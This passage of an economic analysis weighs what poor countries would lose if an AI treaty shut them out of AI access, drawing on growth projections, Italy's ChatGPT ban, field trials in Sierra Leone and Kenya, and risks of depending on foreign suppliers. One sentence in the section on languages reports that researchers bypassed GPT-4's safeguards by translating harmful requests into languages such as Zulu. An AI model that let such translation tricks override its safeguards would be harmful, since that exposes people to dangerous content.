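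The right number for a treaty depends on what members withhold. MIRI's draft would stop chip sales but allow hosted access by default. Most people in poor countries use AI only through hosted services, so their access might barely fall. If members also cut off hosted services, a poor country would have only open models running on hardware it already owned, and 0.5 or less would be more plausible.

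In the model, more than two thirds of the widening in the GDP ratio between the United States and low-income countries would happen even if no country were shut out. With full access, American GDP rises by 5.4% and that of low-income countries by 2.7%, so the ratio widens by 1.054 ÷ 1.027, or 2.6%. With restricted access, low-income countries gain only about 1.7%, and the ratio widens by 3.6%.

### Models that assume AI is for sale

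The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) projects larger numbers over a longer period, to 2040. In its model, firms move tasks from workers to AI services, which raises productivity, and AI lowers the cost of trading. *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025), the working paper behind the projections, describes four scenarios that differ in how far less prepared economies catch up.

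| Scenario | Low-income economies | Middle-income economies | High-income economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catch-up | 7.6% | 10.6% | 13.7% |
| Better digital infrastructure | 11.0% | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| Better infrastructure and wide use of AI | 15.3% | about 14% | 12.4% |
| Catch-up in producing AI services | 11.0% | 12.5% | 12.2% |

Low-income economies gain the least if they do not catch up and the most if they improve their infrastructure and use AI widely. Their gain is 7.6% in the first case and 15.3% in the second, a difference worth about 7% of GDP by 2040. This result assumes that the poorest economies are furthest behind the leaders' productivity in tasks that AI can automate, so they gain the most by approaching it. It is uncertain whether a country like Malawi could close half of its infrastructure gap by 2040, as the optimistic scenario requires.

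The last row of the table, the most relevant to exclusion, shows that getting better at producing AI services adds almost nothing to the gains from better infrastructure alone. The WTO explains that AI services trade easily across borders, so a country can benefit from them without making them. The results support the view that poor countries should put infrastructure and use before an AI industry. But a ban on hosted access would stop Malawi from buying these services, and none of the four scenarios includes such a ban, so the results can't show its effect.

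*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper, models in more detail what a country gains from other countries' use of AI. It estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person across the rich and large economies of the OECD and the G20, or between 1% and 10% over ten years. A country that is slow to adopt AI still benefits, because foreign firms that use it can sell software, financial services and manufactured goods more cheaply. It may also learn from trading partners that use AI well, but its exporters lose customers to them.

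Filippucci and colleagues find that a country relying only on AI gains made abroad would still benefit, but only moderately. Exclusion would put a country in roughly that position. A Malawian shopkeeper barred from using an American model could still buy cheaper goods from firms that use one. The certification scheme would not remove that benefit, because it restricts certain imports from uncertified countries but not exports of ordinary goods to them. However, the estimate is only a rough guide for poor countries. Filippucci and colleagues describe their results outside the OECD and the G20 as rudimentary, and they included those economies mainly to complete the world model.

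The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) gives a much higher figure for AI's potential. In *The Next Great Divergence*, the agency's presentation of its report on Asia and the Pacific, Schellekens (2025) says that AI could add two percentage points or more to annual GDP growth. Over ten years, two points a year would make an economy 22% larger than it would otherwise be, compared with less than 4% for the whole world in the IMF's high version. The presentation includes no scenario in which suppliers refuse access. It attributes the coming divergence to a "capability gap", since countries with good infrastructure and skills gain first, and a "vulnerability gap", since poorer countries have less money to retrain workers or protect people from faulty systems. Its conclusion depends on existing differences in readiness persisting.

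These models all imply that poor countries will probably gain less from AI than rich ones unless they catch up in readiness. Their estimates of the possible gain, and therefore of what a country could lose by being excluded, differ by a factor of five or more. Much of the evidence behind the higher estimates came from trials of chatbots and coding assistants in 2023. Current systems can finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day, so countries with a lot of office work, at least, may have more to lose than those trials implied.

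According to the WTO, about 30% of jobs in high-income economies are highly exposed to AI, but only 5% are in low-income ones, where most people farm, build or trade in person. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide*, a 2025 OECD paper, expects poorer countries to gain less from AI because they have few knowledge-intensive services. But the exposed jobs also matter to people who don't hold them. In low-income economies, 53% of high-skilled workers are in highly exposed occupations, including the people who run banks and government departments.

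### A slower growth rate or a delay

Exclusion could lower a country's growth rate for as long as the exclusion lasts, or it might only delay the benefits the country receives. These two harms look alike in the first year but very different in the twentieth.

Suppose exclusion lowers a country's annual growth rate by 0.5 percentage points. Without exclusion, its economy would be larger by a factor of exp(0.005t) after t years. That is 5.1% larger after ten years (exp(0.05) = 1.051) and 10.5% larger after twenty (exp(0.1) = 1.105). The table shows how much this gap depends on the reduction in annual growth.

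| Growth lost each year | Gap after 10 years | Gap after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 points | 5.1% | 10.5% |
| 1 point | 10.5% | 22.1% |

The IMF's restricted scenario corresponds to the top row. A loss of half a point a year is five times as large, and would be plausible only if AI were worth far more to poor countries than Cerutti and colleagues assumed. At that rate, an average income that would otherwise have stayed at $600 would fall to $571 after ten years and $543 after twenty. Over the twenty years, each person would lose a total of about $580, almost a full year's income.

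The loss from slower growth also continues after the exclusion ends. If the country joined the treaty after ten years and then grew at its normal rate, it would stay about 5% poorer than if it had never been excluded. It would have to grow faster than normal to catch up.

A delay works differently. Let B(t) be the percentage by which AI has raised a country's output by year t. A country that always gets AI d years late has only B(t − d), so at any moment it is missing

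loss = B(t) − B(t − d).

If the benefit grows by the same amount every year, a delay of a given length causes the same loss each year. Spreading the IMF's 2.7% benefit for low-income countries evenly over ten years gives 0.27 points a year. A two-year delay would then cost 0.54% of GDP each year. A six-month delay, close to the lag of the best open models, would cost 0.14%, or less than a dollar a year on an income of $600.

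When progress is fast, a delay of the same length causes a growing loss. If the benefit of AI doubled every two years, a country two years behind would always have half of what it could have had. It would be missing half a point of GDP when the full benefit was 1%, and four points six years later, when the full benefit reached 8%.

Most technologies eventually level off, because everyone who can use them does. Suppose the benefit follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 10% of GDP and reaches half of that in year 10:

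B(t) = 10 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.5(t − 10))).

With a two-year delay, the loss is about 0.5% of GDP in year 5, peaks at 2.4% in year 11, and shrinks to 0.1% by year 20. It is largest in the middle years, when other countries are adopting AI fastest. Over the whole period, the losses add up to a fifth of one year's GDP, which is the 10% ceiling multiplied by the two-year delay.

B depends on how many people use AI as well as on how good the models are. Where only one worker in twenty uses AI, getting a better model this year rather than next hardly changes national output. A delay therefore reduces output most in a country where use is spreading quickly.

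A delay can turn into lower growth if people learn by using the technology. The WTO notes that firms and workers gain expertise by using AI, and that service exporters learn from demanding foreign clients. A Kenyan software firm that spent five years without the best tools might find, once it regained access, that its customers had long-standing contracts with other firms. Nobody knows how much of AI's benefit comes from this kind of experience, so the delay formula is better treated as a lower estimate of the loss.

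### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy is the clearest case of a country losing access to a popular AI system. At the end of March 2023, its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after changing its privacy notices and controls. Because the order was sudden and applied only to Italy, researchers could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere in Europe.

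In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) measured how Italy's ban on ChatGPT affected programmers. They tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared how it changed in Italy and in other European countries when the ban began. Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose, as did use of Tor, software that hides a user's location.

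The drop of half lasted only two days. The researchers attribute it to the disruption of finding a way around the block, which most programmers seem to have done by the middle of the first week. The result is a better measure of the harm from a sudden interruption than of the value of having ChatGPT for a year.

Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data on more than 36,000 users. It found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been spending time on poor suggestions that they could not judge. The larger sample does not support the idea that everyone's output fell by half.

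*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu et al., 2023) compared Italian companies whose work suited generative AI with companies whose work did not. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, the shares of the more exposed companies did about 9% worse. Share prices reflect guesses about the future, including fear of further regulation, so this figure does not measure lost production. But only months after ChatGPT's release, investors evidently thought access to the technology was worth something to ordinary firms.

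This evidence is early and comes from a rich country with many alternatives. Microsoft's Bing, which used a related OpenAI model, stayed available in Italy. Few companies had built ChatGPT into their daily operations by April 2023, but a firm today may have agents handling its invoices and customer messages. A long ban on several suppliers would probably hurt more than Italy's did. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 might have been a better test, but the company switched them off for everyone, so there was no country with access to compare against.

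### Trials in Sierra Leone and Kenya

In trials in poor countries, researchers give AI to people who did not have it. The gain indicates what those people would lose without it.

In a randomised trial in Sierra Leone, pupils used a tutor built on Google's Gemini for eight weeks in teacher-led lessons. Their maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). That gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and it exceeds a typical year's progress there. Stronger pupils gained the most.

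Sierra Leone is among the world's poorest countries, so the trial is good evidence that AI already has something to offer such places. If Google had refused to serve the country, those pupils would have missed the gain, unless an open model could have taught them equally well. It is less clear what a whole school system would lose. The eight-week trial was too short to show whether pupils keep what they learned, and a ministry would have to repeat the result in thousands of schools, many of which lack electricity and have classes of sixty or more.

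A trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya had a less encouraging result, reported by Nicholas Otis and colleagues in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024). Some owners got access through WhatsApp to an adviser built on GPT-4, and the others received a standard business guide. After five months, the two groups had similar average revenues and profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained roughly 15 to 20% from the adviser, while those whose businesses had been struggling did about 8 to 10% worse with it than they would have without it.

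In both trials, the people who started out ahead gained the most from AI. Exclusion would therefore hurt the best pupils and the most capable businesses first. A poor country has few of these and depends on them for teachers, jobs and exports. The Kenyan trial also shows why access to a model does not automatically make a country richer, because people have to know which of its suggestions to ignore.

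### Electricity, skills and the spread of earlier technologies

Many development economists think poor countries mainly lack the means to use AI. According to the World Bank, only about 15% of Malawians had electricity in 2023. In Asia and the Pacific, a region that includes several of the leading AI developers, about a quarter of people are offline. Fewer than one in five of the region's rural residents can do a basic calculation in a spreadsheet, according to a UNDP article, *The Next Great Divergence* (2026). Women in South Asia can be up to 40% less likely than men to own a smartphone. A treaty that guaranteed all these people hosted access to AI would change nothing for most of them in its first few years.

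Businesses face similar obstacles, and lack of permission can't explain the differences in their use of AI. In a 2025 survey by the WTO and the International Chamber of Commerce, fewer than a third of firms in low-income and lower-middle-income economies used AI, although suppliers served most of those economies. Across all countries, 41% of small firms used it, compared with more than 60% of large ones.

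One Laptop per Child is the standard cautionary example of supplying technology by itself. The programme gave cheap computers to schoolchildren in poor countries, often without training their teachers or providing a reliable internet connection. Julian Cristia and colleagues evaluated it in more than 300 rural primary schools in Peru and found that, after 15 months, children had far more access to computers, but found no improvement in maths or reading. The Sierra Leone trial may have gone better partly because teachers led the lessons.

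Historical evidence over a longer period supports the same view. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018) studied how 25 technologies, from mechanised spinning to the internet, spread over two centuries. For each country they estimated an adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival, and an intensity of use, how much people used it once it arrived. A country that got telephones early but has only a few thousand for ten million people has a short lag and a low intensity.

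The delay between a technology's arrival in rich countries and its arrival in poor ones has shrunk greatly. Early industrial machinery took around a century to reach many poor countries, while mobile phones and the internet took well under two decades. But the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use new technologies has grown. Comin and Mestieri conclude that late arrival explains a significant part of the divergence in incomes during the nineteenth century, and that less intensive use explains the divergence in the twentieth.

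AI has followed the recent pattern so far. Chatbots reached most countries within months of their release, but people in rich countries use them far more. If Comin and Mestieri's finding holds for AI, a delay of six months or even two years would matter much less to a poor country's income than failing to use AI widely once it arrives.

That reading has limits. The technologies studied mostly spread slowly because they were expensive or hard to use, and rarely because foreign governments had agreed to withhold them. Exclusion can delay a technology's arrival and also reduce how intensively a country uses it. A bank that expects to lose its AI supplier will not redesign its loan department around AI, and a country that cannot buy chips may have to ration the computing it has. The history shows that intensity of use matters, but not that a ban would leave it unchanged.

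Poor infrastructure may also be less of an obstacle to AI than it was to earlier technologies. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, Daniel Björkegren and colleagues (2025) studied 469 teachers in Sierra Leone who sent about 40,000 questions to a chatbot over 17 months. A typical web page used thousands of times as much data as a chatbot's reply, so asking the chatbot was 87% cheaper than searching the web, even after paying for the model. Other teachers, who did not know the source of each answer, rated the chatbot's answers as more relevant and more often correct. A weak connection was therefore a reason for these teachers to use AI, and losing access would have sent them back to web search, which cost more and gave answers that were rated worse.

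People in poor countries have also made good use of new infrastructure when it came. Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen's *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019) compares places in 12 African countries before and after undersea cables brought fast internet. It finds that employment rose substantially in the places that got connected, including among less educated workers. Kenya's mobile payment system, M-Pesa, spread to people who had never had a bank account, and Cerutti and colleagues cite it as evidence that a country can skip a stage of development. M-Pesa needed simple phones and a network of local agents rather than a bank branch in every village. But the British company Vodafone had developed the system, so M-Pesa also depended on foreign technology that nobody was withholding.

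### When both access and readiness matter

The two views may describe different countries, or different people in the same country, which would explain why they seem to conflict. For example, suppose readiness and access are each rated from 0 to 1, and AI would be worth 10 units to a country that scores 1 on both. The IMF's formula multiplies the two, so a country with readiness of 0.4 and full access gains 10 × 0.4 × 1 = 4 units. Alternatively, the scarcer of the two may set the limit, in which case the gain is 10 times the lower score.

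| Readiness | How the two combine | Gain with full access | Gain with access of 0.5 | Loss from exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Multiplied | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | Multiplied | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.4 | Scarcer one sets the limit | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Scarcer one sets the limit | 8 | 5 | 3 |

If access and readiness multiply, even an unready country loses half of its gain when it is shut out. If the scarcer of the two sets the limit, the same country loses nothing, because it could not have used the extra access. Under both rules, the loss grows as the country becomes readier. A lack of readiness can therefore be the main obstacle today, even though exclusion causes a larger loss later.

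Each rule fits some of the evidence. A village with no electricity can't use a chatbot, so it loses nothing directly from a ban. A ministry in the capital with trained staff, computers and a good connection would lose almost as much as a ministry in Europe. The Sierra Leone trial looks more like multiplication, because pupils gained overall and stronger pupils gained most. The struggling business owners in Kenya look more like the other rule, or worse, because better access did not help them at all.

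National averages hide how unevenly the losses fall. If a tenth of a country's people could use AI well and a ban cost each of them 5% of their income, the direct loss would be only 0.5% of national income if they earned the average. They probably earn much more, so the figure would be higher. Other people also depend on their work. A doctor who loses a diagnostic tool affects every patient, and a tax official who works more slowly collects less money for roads and schools. GDP also misses some of the harm. If attackers shut down a hospital because it lacked the newest security tools, patients' records and perhaps lives would be lost, yet the repair bill would count towards GDP.

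In the IMF's formula, raising low-income countries to the level of their best-prepared peer lifts their preparedness index from 0.38 to 0.48 and their own productivity gain by about a quarter. A country whose access was halved would have to double its preparedness to compensate. Bangladesh, at 0.38, would have to reach 0.76, the current level of Finland and Estonia. No country could do that quickly, so if the formula is roughly right, a poor government facing a serious cutoff should not expect to offset it with better schools and broadband alone.

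A government that already has full access gains little from further guarantees of supply and should spend first on electricity, teachers and cheap data. But the value of each kind of spending also depends on the other. If the benefit from AI is proportional to readiness multiplied by access, raising readiness from 0.4 to 0.8 is worth 4 units to a country with full access but only 2 to a country with half. A ministry that expects to remain outside a treaty therefore has less reason to train its staff or connect its clinics to AI services, and a lender has less reason to finance the work. After fifteen years, an economist might conclude that the country's main problem was low readiness and overlook that exclusion had helped cause it.

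## What follows when a country depends on foreign AI

A country that joins a treaty to avoid exclusion will mostly rent its AI from companies abroad. It gets the benefits that excluded countries miss, but it pays for them in foreign currency, and the supplier or the supplier's government can still end the service. Joining therefore does much more to narrow the gap in who can use AI than the gaps in who earns money from it and who controls it.

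### Wages saved at home, fees paid abroad

Suppose an accounting firm in Lilongwe, Malawi's capital, pays its clerks 100 for a batch of bookkeeping, then hands the work to a foreign AI agent. Let P be the agent's fee and R what the clerks add to national income in their next jobs. Before the switch, the work gave the country 100 in wages. Afterwards the firm and its customers keep 100 − P and the clerks bring in R, so

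change in national income = (100 − P) + R − 100 = R − P.

The country gains if the clerks' next jobs are worth more than the fee. The fee depends on how the firm and the supplier divide the saving. If the agent costs its supplier 10 to run, they have 90 to divide. A supplier that takes 20% of the 90 charges 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 28, while one that takes 80% charges 82.

| What the clerks add in their next jobs | Change in national income, fee of 28 | Change in national income, fee of 82 |
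|---|---|---|
| 90 | +62 | +8 |
| 50 | +22 | −32 |
| 0 | −28 | −82 |

The firm saves 72 at the lower fee and 18 at the higher one, whatever happens to the clerks, so it will switch even when the country loses.

An exporter can do better. If the firm keeps books for British clients, a cheaper service may win it more of them. If the clerks stay unemployed and the fee is 82, but the new clients bring in an extra 100 after all AI fees, the country is 18 better off.

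*Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) includes this difference between exporters and local services in a model of a small economy. The results are worst when wages have already fallen to the lowest level at which people will take paid work, so that further automation leaves people idle. Using more foreign agents in local services then always lowers national income if the agents' cost to suppliers stays the same. It also lowers output measured at constant prices if suppliers capture more than about 15% of the saving, even if the agents cost almost nothing to run. For exporters, the threshold is about 66%, because cheaper production lets them sell more abroad and earn the currency to pay for the agents.

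Those thresholds use Brazil's national accounts for 2014. Levy Yeyati had no data on what suppliers capture or how many tasks agents have taken over, so the model shows where losses could occur but not whether Brazil is losing today. Consumers can gain even when national income falls. If income falls by 3% but cheaper services lower prices by 5%, people can buy about 2% more (0.97 ÷ 0.95 = 1.021).

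Paying for foreign AI in dollars also exposes users to price rises when their own currency falls. In November 2023 Malawi's central bank devalued the kwacha from about 1,180 to 1,700 to the dollar, which raised the price of a $20 subscription overnight from about 23,600 kwacha to 34,000.

### How suppliers set prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) examines a country whose firms depend on AI from a single foreign company. In the paper's main model, firms replace unskilled workers with AI, and those workers move into another part of the economy, where their wages fall. The supplier raises its price until firms barely prefer AI to the workers it replaced. Production costs therefore fall much less than the labour savings would allow, so consumers benefit little and the profit goes abroad. The displaced workers can be hurt both by lower wages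 and by the supplier's price increases. The country as a whole can end up poorer than it was without AI.

The supplier can charge for each use, for access, or both. Suppose it charges firms $1 a task, and a regulator caps that at 50 cents. The supplier could respond with an access fee of $5,000 a year. A firm with 10,000 tasks would still pay $10,000, but the bill for a firm with 2,000 tasks would triple, from $2,000 to $6,000. Some small firms would close, leaving customers with less choice. Athey and Scott Morton therefore argue that regulators need to control both fees.

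AI suppliers are far from this kind of monopoly today. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) finds that the industry's structure poses significant risks to competition, but also that prices for language models are falling and specialised developers are competing. Stanford's 2025 AI index reported that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell in about two years from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (the word fragments by which suppliers bill). Open models also limit what suppliers of closed models can charge. At present, a poor country's situation is probably closer to the left-hand column of the table than to the right.

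Prices may behave differently once a country has given up the alternative. Levy Yeyati's model includes a second round of bargaining, when the contract comes up for renewal. With s for the supplier's share of the saving, H for the cost of doing the work at home and c for the supplier's own cost,

price = s × H + (1 − s) × c.

Suppose a foreign AI agent costs 10 to run, and its provider charges the midpoint between that and the cost of having clerks do the job. While clerks can do the job for 100, the price is 55. If five years later most clerks have forgotten the work or left the profession, and hiring and training new ones would raise the cost to 150, the renewal price is 80, although the agent costs no more to run. No single firm could have prevented this by keeping a few clerks, because the price depends on the skills available in the whole country.

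A rival supplier limits how much a foreign AI company can raise its prices. If the rival offers the same service for 40 and switching costs 15, the first company can't charge more than 55 without giving its customer a reason to leave. If switching costs 30, because the customer has built its records and software around the first company's service, the limit rises to 70. A country can therefore become more dependent on its supplier while advertised AI prices fall, if switching becomes more expensive.

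### Call centres as a test

Outsourced services should show these effects early, since call centres employ many people in poorer countries to do work that chatbots can partly do. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, the American workforce-data company Revelio Labs estimates that the world's call-centre workforce is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

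The fall in call-centre employment began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move in line with other office employment. Since ChatGPT's release, it has stalled or fallen while other office employment has kept growing. A general slowdown is therefore an unlikely explanation, but other causes specific to call centres, such as companies moving customers to apps, are still possible.

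Of the former call-centre workers in these countries who changed jobs, 10.8% went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. In the bookkeeping example's terms, R is above zero for most of these people but often below their old wage. The figures leave out anyone who found no new job, so they probably make the outcome look better than it was.

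In the Philippines, one of the world's largest call-centre exporters, contact centres and related business services added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to industry figures cited in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times opinion article by the economist J.C. Punongbayan. The wider outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion. The figures come from trade associations, which have an interest in reporting good news. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports the same total from one of these associations, which credits AI with helping the industry.

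Both sets of figures could be right. The Philippine category is broader than call centres, and the country may be taking work from richer countries as the world total shrinks. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that AI makes it easier to sell labour across borders by removing language barriers (Fortune, 2026). An early translation tool on eBay increased exports by 17.5% in the same way.

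The Philippine industry has still lowered its expectations, from an original target of 2.5 million workers by 2028 to a best case of 2.14 million. Ammachchi (2026) reports in *The Philippine Paradox* that export revenue is still rising while job growth slows. This pattern is consistent with AI adoption, though revenue figures don't show how much of the money goes to foreign AI suppliers. Punongbayan adds that American proposals to bring call centres home may be discouraging clients, and that total employment figures can't isolate the effect of AI.

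One study found that AI assistance raised the number of problems support workers solved per hour by 15%. If all Philippine support centres achieved that and the number of problems stayed the same, they would need 87% of their current staff (1 ÷ 1.15), a loss of about 220,000 jobs. They would keep everyone if lower costs brought in 15% more work.

Treaty membership would help a Philippine company get AI tools, but it would not stop an American client from replacing the company with a chatbot. A company in a country outside the treaty would face the same loss of customers without the tools to compete.

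### Labour-saving technology and poor countries

Before ChatGPT was released, the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that technology can enrich the world while making whole countries poorer. Many poor countries rely on exporting goods that take a lot of cheap labour to make. If machines replace that labour, the price of those exports falls relative to the price of the countries' imports.

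In their simplest model, world output per worker is k^α, where k is the amount of capital per worker and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Capital here includes machines and advanced skills. Workers get the rest, so the wage is

w = (1 − α) × k^α.

A labour-saving invention raises α, capital's share of income. If capital per worker, k, is 3 and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5, output per worker rises 12%, from 1.55 to 1.73, while the wage falls 7%, from 0.93 to 0.87. A country that owns only labour therefore loses 7% of its income, even though the world as a whole becomes richer.

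Wages can still rise if capital is plentiful enough for the extra output to outweigh workers' smaller share of it. With k = 10, the same invention raises wages by about 5%. Businesses will also build more capital over time, which tends to raise wages, so in the simplest version of the model workers gain in the long run. They may still lose if the gains go to the owners of things nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals.

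A government can tax the winners and compensate the losers within its own country. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no international body can do this between countries, and that governments mostly care about their own citizens. They propose global rules on competition, intellectual property and the taxation of digital companies. A treaty that gave its members access to AI but included no such rules would not compensate for lost export income.

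Later evidence suggests that generative AI has hit workers in rich countries first. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, and that the risk is more than three times as high in rich countries. The Bank argues that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might have taken a century, if governments quickly improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions.

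The 4.5% figure is only a partial answer to the argument. It counts jobs that AI could automate, while Korinek and Stiglitz are concerned with export prices, which automation elsewhere can lower. A garment exporter in Bangladesh could lose orders to a robotic factory in Texas even if no Bangladeshi firm automated. However, their example of a threatened export is simple manufactured goods such as textiles, and generative AI suits office work better than manual work. Cheap expert advice for farmers and nurses could also raise incomes, an effect their simple model leaves out.

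### Worse answers in some languages

Foreign developers have little commercial reason to serve languages whose speakers can't pay much. OpenAI has tested its models on an exam of general knowledge and reasoning that professionals translated into 14 languages. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored about 84% in Spanish and 62% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of Nigerians speak. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored about 91% in Spanish and 81% in Yoruba.

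The gap between Spanish and Yoruba shrank from 22 points to 10 in little more than a year. But GPT-5 still got 19% of the Yoruba questions wrong, compared with 9% of the Spanish ones, so a Yoruba speaker could expect about twice as many errors as a Spanish speaker. Newer models may have narrowed the gap further. Chichewa was not among the 14 languages tested.

A translated exam can also overstate how useful a model is locally. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that 28% of the questions in *Global MMLU* (2024) depended on knowledge of a particular culture. Of those that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. A model could therefore score well on the exam in Yoruba without knowing much about Nigerian land law.

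Speakers of some languages also pay more for the same answer, because suppliers charge by the token and some languages need more tokens. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that a text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. OpenAI later reduced the number of tokens for several Indian languages, by a factor of 4.4 for Gujarati. Safeguards can also be weaker in less common languages. In another 2023 study, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of a set of harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu.

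The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* concludes that developing countries need to adapt imported AI to local languages and institutions. A treaty could give them access to AI systems, but if those systems were hosted by the supplier, they could change only what the supplier allowed.

### Foreign law and foreign content rules

When a ministry sends its records to a foreign company's hosted model, another country's law may apply to them. A 2018 American law requires US technology companies to hand over data that a court or investigator lawfully demands, even if it is stored abroad. In June 2025 a director of Microsoft's French business told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French public data would never reach American authorities without France's consent. He added that no such transfer had ever happened. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to support the state's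 intelligence work.

Even when a country keeps its data on servers at home, the World Bank notes that a foreign cloud provider's government may still be able to access it, for example in a serious criminal investigation. The risk may be small for a school but considerable for a foreign ministry.

Suppliers also decide what their models will discuss. In 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections in India and many other countries. Google reasonably feared spreading false information, but voters in those countries had no say in the decision. DeepSeek's own app avoids subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

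A country with a large market can press a foreign AI company to change its model. In 2024, after Gemini gave an unflattering answer about India's prime minister, an Indian minister said the answer had broken the law, and Google promptly said it was fixing the problem. Malawi, a much smaller market, could not expect the same response, but it could change an open model itself. The American company Perplexity did this in 2025 when it retrained DeepSeek's published weights to answer censored questions.

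### When a supplier withdraws a service

The American directive of June 2026 stopped two AI models, but companies and governments had been withdrawing other digital services for years. In October 2019 Adobe told customers in Venezuela that it would close all their accounts within three weeks because of American sanctions. The accounts belonged to designers, photographers and newspapers, although the sanctions targeted Venezuela's government. Adobe later obtained a licence from the American government and kept the accounts open.

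In July 2025, Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, which runs about 8% of India's oil-refining capacity, because of European Union sanctions. The EU had sanctioned Nayara days earlier because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49% of it. India had imposed no such sanctions, and Nayara had paid for its licences. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after the cutoff.

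Poor countries can also lose a service by accident. The US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network published hunger forecasts for around 30 countries, including Malawi. Its website went offline in January 2025, when the United States froze foreign aid, and stayed down for months. Aid agencies in Malawi lost the forecasts even though the freeze was not aimed at that country.

Losing an AI service could be harder to recover from if staff have forgotten or never learned the work. Suppose a tax office has 40 clerks who process 2,000 forms a day, 50 each. With a hosted model, 10 clerks can process the same number, and the office lets the other 30 go. If the office loses access to the model, the remaining clerks can process only 500 forms a day. After 20 working days, the office has a backlog of 30,000 forms, which would have taken the original staff 15 days to clear.

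A country can't stockpile access to a hosted model as it can fuel, medicine or spare parts, because the supplier's computers produce each answer only when a user asks for it. Even if the country buys credits in advance, the supplier can refuse to honour them. A government can keep what a model has already produced, such as translated textbooks or working software. To keep the ability to translate new textbooks or fix new faults, it needs a copy of the model's weights and machines to run them.

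### Pressure on foreign policy

Governments have long influenced other countries through the things those countries depend on. In 1990 the United States cut off about $70 million in aid to Yemen after it voted against authorising force against Iraq at the UN Security Council. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% on average while it held one of the council's rotating seats.

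The United States has used a digital service in a similar way. In March 2025 it suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images and American intelligence after a public argument between the two countries' presidents. It restored both within about a week, when Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal.

Dependence often influences a country's decisions without anyone making a threat. The World Bank argues that a country which relies on another for trade and defence will take that into account when it chooses technology. Countries close to the European Union were more likely to ratify an international agreement on genetically modified organisms early, while those closer to the United States ratified late or not at all. Similarly, most signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration depend on the United States for defence and trade more than it depends on them. The Bank acknowledges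 that some signatories may have wanted the investment, so the pattern does not prove that dependence led them to sign.

Dependence also makes it harder to tax the fees that go abroad. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% tax on large digital companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. A poor country that wanted to keep some of its AI spending at home would have much less power than Canada to resist such pressure.

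### What makes a country harder to cut off

Using several suppliers is the simplest protection, and it also holds down prices. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it blocked access to its models from China in July 2024, and Chinese developers competed for its customers by offering free credits and help with switching. But using two American suppliers gives little protection against an American order, since the same order can cover both. Suppliers from rival countries give better protection, though the World Bank warns that their systems may not work well together and that their governments' rules may conflict.

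A contract can require notice before a service ends, and a few months might be enough for a hospital to move its records and retrain its staff. But a company cannot promise to break the law, so sanctions and export controls override most contracts. Microsoft told European governments in April 2025 that it would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services there, and that it would write this promise into its contracts. A small African government would struggle to get the same terms alone, though several could ask for them together. A treaty could go further by requiring member governments to give notice before they restricted another member's access.

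Model weights held locally are the strongest protection because no foreign order can switch them off. A small reserve that Malawi could afford would need regular use, since staff who have never run the local model will not manage it well in a crisis. Russia's payment system shows that a tested fallback can work. Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks in March 2014, and Russia then built its own system for processing domestic card payments. When both companies left in March 2022, Russian cards stopped working abroad but kept working at home.

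### Bargaining with minerals and energy

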